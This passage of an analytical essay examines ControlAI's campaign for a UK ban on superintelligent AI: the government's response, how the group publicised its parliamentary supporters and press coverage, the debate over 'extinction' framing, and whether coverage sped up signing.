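The government rejected the bill before Sobel presented it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported early that afternoon that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The government's October proposal for powers to inspect AI companies looks like one result.

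That reply gave a judgement but little reasoning. The Cabinet Office gave more detail the next day, in response to questions about Hubinger's warning. Its spokesperson told the Press Association that Britain had the best-funded AI security institute in the world, said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone", and argued that policy should rest on evidence. Sobel could agree with the second point, since his bill would oblige ministers to seek a global agreement. He and the government disagree over whether Britain should ban superintelligence first and negotiate afterwards.

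Later in September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different answer at the Labour Party conference. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) asked lawyers about this claim in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, an article for Tech Policy Press.

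John Buyers of the law firm CMS told her that Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers can lawfully train AI on material they own or license. If they use other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the use is unlikely to be a crime. British copyright law also does little to restrict AI trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim against Stability AI about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and the High Court rejected a further claim because the model did not store copies of the pictures. Sobel's bill would cover deploying and operating superintelligence as well as developing it, so it would apply to an American system running in a British data centre, which Narayan's argument does not cover.

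His point about infrastructure is also weak because ministers are trying to end the shortage, which makes it a poor substitute for a ban. Narayan put Britain's data centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, below his own department's estimate of 1.6 for autumn 2024. Official projections for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need.

Few critics attacked the bill itself. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, came closest to offering an alternative. He proposed a treaty for the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence" that would be "not a ban on innovation", which would let somebody build the technology that Sobel wanted to outlaw. He also mentioned the suspicion that talk of extinction was marketing before AI companies sold shares to the public. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)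 reported a similar objection to the American bill, that "doomerism" is another form of hype and society should focus on AI's more ordinary effects. The suspicion is reasonable about a company's publicity but less convincing about Coxon, since he had just left his job.

### The campaign fades from the story

openDemocracy republished Breese's article on 8 October as *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. It is about a government that wants to lead but can't decide how far its rules should go, or whether to deal first with future catastrophe or with present harms such as a false intelligence report that could have led to fighting. Breese calls superintelligence "hypothetical" and credits Coxon's resignation with bringing it to wide public attention. That is a generous reading of one resignation, given that TIME and the Guardian had been reporting on the subject for well over a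 year, but it fits the pattern of September, when company insiders made bigger headlines than parliamentarians did.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the warnings himself, telling a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of it (Self, *Burnham*, Politics.co.uk, 2026). Neither that article nor PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) mentions ControlAI, Sobel or the bill in its headline or summary. Burnham's language is close to the campaign's, but his principle would not stop a company from building superintelligence if it persuaded governments that humans would stay in charge.

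## How ControlAI publicised its supporters

ControlAI publicised its supporters itself as well as through reporters. It announced new supporters by name and showed their pictures on its website beside press coverage.

### From a signature to a newspaper's logo

On the page with its statement, ControlAI asks for signatures and publicity together, inviting any MP or peer who would be "happy to have your name and face appear here" to send a quick email.

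ControlAI then usually posted the new supporter's name and the new total on social media. On 3 November 2025 it put the total at more than 85. Later that month it announced Lord Goldsmith as the 90th supporter, followed by the Labour MP John McDonnell and the Conservative peer Lord Randall, who was the 92nd. McDonnell is well to the left of his party, so his support alongside that of two Conservatives helped show that the campaign was cross-party.

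The posts also help show when names were added to the list on the website. McDonnell, Goldsmith and Randall are the 90th, 91st and 92nd different names on it, so ControlAI seems to add people in roughly the order they sign. If so, Baroness Berger, whom Fortune described in July 2026 as "leading the charge", was about the 112th to join, some time after the Guardian's report.

ControlAI publishes a weekly newsletter on Substack that combines AI news with updates on the campaign. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author report that the mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK. ControlAI claims "200,000+ readers" for the newsletter in *Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, an earlier version of its home page, and uses the same figure when inviting the public to sign a statement. These "readers" are probably the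 people on the mailing list, not all of whom will read the emails.

Some of those emails ask people to write to their representatives. ControlAI's home page says that lawmakers support the campaign "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". lgonza and the co-author put the number of emails to British lawmakers at over 10,000 and estimate that they directly produced only five to ten of the 125 supporters, or 4% to 8%.

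The Guardian reported on Monday 8 December that ControlAI had reached 100 supporters. Hersey attributed the news to ControlAI the next day, and ControlAI published its own blog post on Thursday 11 December. In the post, which Friedman quoted, ControlAI called its supporters "the world's first such coalition to recognize the threat posed by AI".

Whether that is true depends on what "such" covers. According to lgonza and the co-author, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI when the campaign began, so it is plausible that nobody had previously gathered a large group of lawmakers around that risk. But "the threat posed by AI" is much broader, and 60 UK lawmakers had already signed PauseAI's letter about AI safety in August.

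The August 2026 version of ControlAI's home page shows the logos of news outlets under the words "Featured in", just above the names of supporters. The logos link to articles, including TIME's article on the YouGov poll, the Guardian's December report and an NBC News story about watermarks and deepfakes, which has little to do with parliamentarians.

One of the links leads to a Washington Post report that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The report describes how AI safety groups, including ControlAI, pay online creators to spread their message. It also says that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. ControlAI's page is headed "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". "Featured in" is accurate even for a sceptical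 article, but a visitor who doesn't click will probably take the logo as a sign of approval.

ControlAI treats coverage as an achievement in other places too. Its page about its UK work mentions The Telegraph's coverage of the "kill switch" amendment in the same sentence as the MPs who backed the amendment. A March 2026 copy of its press page, in Longterm Wiki's *Media and Updates*, mixes news reports with ControlAI's own videos and updates. The wiki's summary of that page refers to "scores of MPs" joining the call for regulation, the same mistake that City AM and Digital Watch made.

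### Articles by Miotti and by supporters

Opinion articles gave the campaign space to argue for a ban, which news reports rarely did. In *The AI Ban We Need*, published in TIME's issue of 24 November 2025, Miotti (2025) wrote that no country, company or person knows how to control machines much more competent than people. Satellite images of the ozone hole, a global danger that countries reduced by acting together, illustrated the article. At that time ControlAI was asking British lawmakers to sign a call for regulation, a milder demand, which the Guardian reported two weeks later.

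In a 2026 Spectator article, *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, Miotti supported his argument with news of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model's abilities are good evidence that AI can do dangerous things, but weaker evidence for his larger claim that AI systems are becoming threats in their own right, because a person could have directed the same attacks.

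Miotti (2026) argued in the online magazine Persuasion that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. ControlAI recommended the essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, on Substack as "a great new piece" by its chief executive. Persuasion also published a rebuttal. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* disputed the assumption that systems like ChatGPT and Claude are close to a sudden jump into runaway superintelligence, and traced that assumption to science fiction.

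The reply's subtitle, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," is wrong if taken literally, because Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning before anyone had managed it. A better objection is that a ban has immediate drawbacks, while the danger depends on a forecast. The reply gave Persuasion's readers a direct argument against the campaign, which the newspaper reports of December 2025 had not included.

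Alex Sobel wrote both of the articles by a supporter in LabourList and PoliticsHome, so they show one MP's commitment rather than many MPs writing for the press. In the first, from 15 December 2025, he cited the "more than 100 cross-party parliamentarians" who joined him in supporting ControlAI's statement. But the law he proposed in LabourList went further than that statement. It would have made the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with the AI Security Institute as the likely regulator. Although he quoted the statement's sentence on binding regulation, a reader in a hurry could easily have counted all the parliamentarians as supporters of his ban.

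Lord Browne made a similar case in 2026 in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. The government wanted AI "sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology, and Browne replied that true sovereignty requires humanity to stay in control. He called prohibition "a sure-shot way" to achieve this. That is too confident, because a ban in one country would not stop an American or Chinese company, but he also wanted Britain to take the lead internationally.

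### Why ControlAI wants the signatures to be public

ControlAI wants public support from MPs, not just private promises of their votes, because it thinks public support creates common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in a group when everybody knows it, everybody knows that the others know it, and so on. In a comment under its impact report, ControlAI (2026) said it wanted to make sure that "people know that other people know about this risk". It added that the more people it reaches, "the faster things can compound".

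Publicising supporters makes sense in a parliament. Suppose that 50 MPs privately worry about superintelligence, but each stays quiet for fear that colleagues will laugh, and takes the others' silence as proof that nobody else is worried. A list of names and faces shows them that some colleagues agree. The next MP to sign risks less embarrassment, especially if the list already includes a former defence secretary.

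News coverage should help more than a newsletter, because an MP who sees the list in the Guardian can assume that colleagues have seen it too. Few MPs would assume that about a campaign group's email, and most of ControlAI's subscribers are American.

But common knowledge is only useful if people have learned the right thing, and ControlAI has described the position of its supporters in several ways:

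| Where | What supporters do, in ControlAI's description |
|---|---|
| Social media posts, November 2025 | Acknowledge the extinction risk from AI |
| Blog post, December 2025 | "Recognize the threat posed by AI" |
| Impact report, March 2026 | Recognise superintelligence as a national security threat |
| Home page, August 2026 | Support a "campaign on preventing extinction risk from AI" |

The impact report is the most accurate, since the statement presents national security as the supporters' own concern and extinction as the experts'. The home page accurately describes ControlAI's campaign, but not quite what people signed. The November posts go furthest beyond what they signed. Many supporters probably accept that the risk of extinction exists, but their signatures alone don't prove it.

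ControlAI asks the public to sign a stronger statement than the one parliamentarians supported. *Sign our open statement* says experts warn that AI "threatens human extinction", while the parliamentarians' version says only that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The public statement also demands immediate rules "to prevent the development of dangerous AI models". Just below it, ControlAI adds that more than 100 UK lawmakers "have supported our statement about AI Risk", but a visitor has no obvious way of knowing that the lawmakers supported a different statement.

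### The argument over "extinction"

ControlAI's staff sometimes feared that early warnings from Parliament about the word "extinction" were right. The warnings proved badly wrong, at least for a sentence that attributes the concern to Nobel Prize winners and company bosses. It is still unknown how many parliamentarians would sign "I believe AI could cause human extinction". ControlAI also never tested a version without the word, which might have attracted more signatories.

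The public may react differently to the extinction argument. A technology founder writing on a forum for effective altruists accepts that the argument worked on parliamentarians and calls such efforts vital. But the founder says extinction is the wrong frame for building public pressure, because people act on harms that are close, concrete and possible to fight.

The main evidence is a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, extinction came last with 14. The index is relative, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a similar result from survey work by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned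 about AI, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI.

Alarming language attracts attention. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told the Inquirer's reporter that one of his videos did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. But watching a video takes much less effort than writing to an MP. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and America suggest that stories about existential risk do not make people care less about immediate harms, but that finding doesn't show that such stories get people to act.

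ControlAI can reasonably use the word with lawmakers even if the critic is right about voters, because lawmakers get 45 minutes with two specialists and a list of eminent names, rather than just the headline a voter sees. But ControlAI uses its bluntest wording with the public, where the evidence for it is weakest.

### Eighteen publications and fourteen videos

In its impact report, ControlAI counts 18 "media publications" that resulted from its work between December 2024 and January 2026, and 14 videos with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them. The 18 publications are "on risk from superintelligent AI", a much wider category than news about British supporters, and could include Miotti's own articles as well as independent reporting. ControlAI also decided which publications to count as "resulting from our work", and this is hard to check because a journalist might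 have written the story anyway.

The subscriber total measures the videos' potential audience. It counts anyone who follows two of the channels twice, and many subscribers skip any given video. Even so, according to the Inquirer, one paid collaboration in 2025 reached 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science channel SciShow reached 1.8 million. Together, these two videos had more than 400 times as many views as everything ControlAI posted on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, which had received just over 8,000 views by April.

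ControlAI paid for at least some of this, which the phrase "in collaboration with" does not make clear. Creators of sponsored videos also don't necessarily agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, who made the SciShow post, told the Inquirer that he takes the various views seriously but leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

The report also counts more than 160,000 messages that over 30,000 constituents sent to American and British lawmakers. That averages about five each, so the message total is a better measure of how active these people were than of how many there were.

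### Did coverage speed up signing?

If public signatures encourage other politicians to sign, supporters should join faster as the list grows and newspapers report it. The published totals allow a rough test of this. The table's Westminster columns use the order of names in ControlAI's list to separate MPs and peers from members of the devolved legislatures.

| Period | All supporters | Per month | Westminster only | Per month |
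|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February to 3 November 2025 | 16 to 85 | 8 | 15 to 56 | 5 |
| 3 November to 8 December 2025 | 85 to 100 | 13 | 56 to 70 | 12 |
| 8 December 2025 to 5 May 2026 | 100 to 125 | 5 | 70 to 93 | 5 |

The number of supporters grew fastest before the Guardian's report, so the report cannot have caused that growth. The Guardian may instead have covered the campaign because the total was nearing 100. ControlAI may also have pushed harder to reach that number.

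After the report, growth fell from about eight supporters a month to about five. Almost all of the fall came from the devolved legislatures, where ControlAI had gained about 28 supporters by early November and then only three more by May, so it is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. At Westminster, people signed at about the same pace after the report as they had for most of 2025. Coverage may have kept up a rate that would otherwise have dropped as ControlAI ran out of receptive people to approach, but there is no sign of the acceleration that compounding would produce.

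These rates are imprecise. "More than 85" could mean 89, and "more than 100" could mean 101, in which case the five-week rate falls from 13 a month to about 10. ControlAI's website is not a reliable guide to dates, because its home page still read "over 100" in June 2026, a month after the count had reached 125. The Westminster figures also depend on the whole list being in order, which the November posts confirm for only a few names.

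Other things changed at the same time. lgonza and the co-author write that emails from constituents grew mainly in the second half of 2025. Miotti's TIME essay appeared in the middle of the fast period. Parliament broke for Christmas soon after the Guardian's report, and in early 2026 ControlAI was busy with two Lords debates and the "kill switch" amendment. A slow month could reflect any of these, or fewer briefings.

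ControlAI presumably knows when each person signed and when each briefing took place. Comparing those dates and asking new supporters whether they had seen any coverage would show whether November was busy because of the news or because staff held more meetings.
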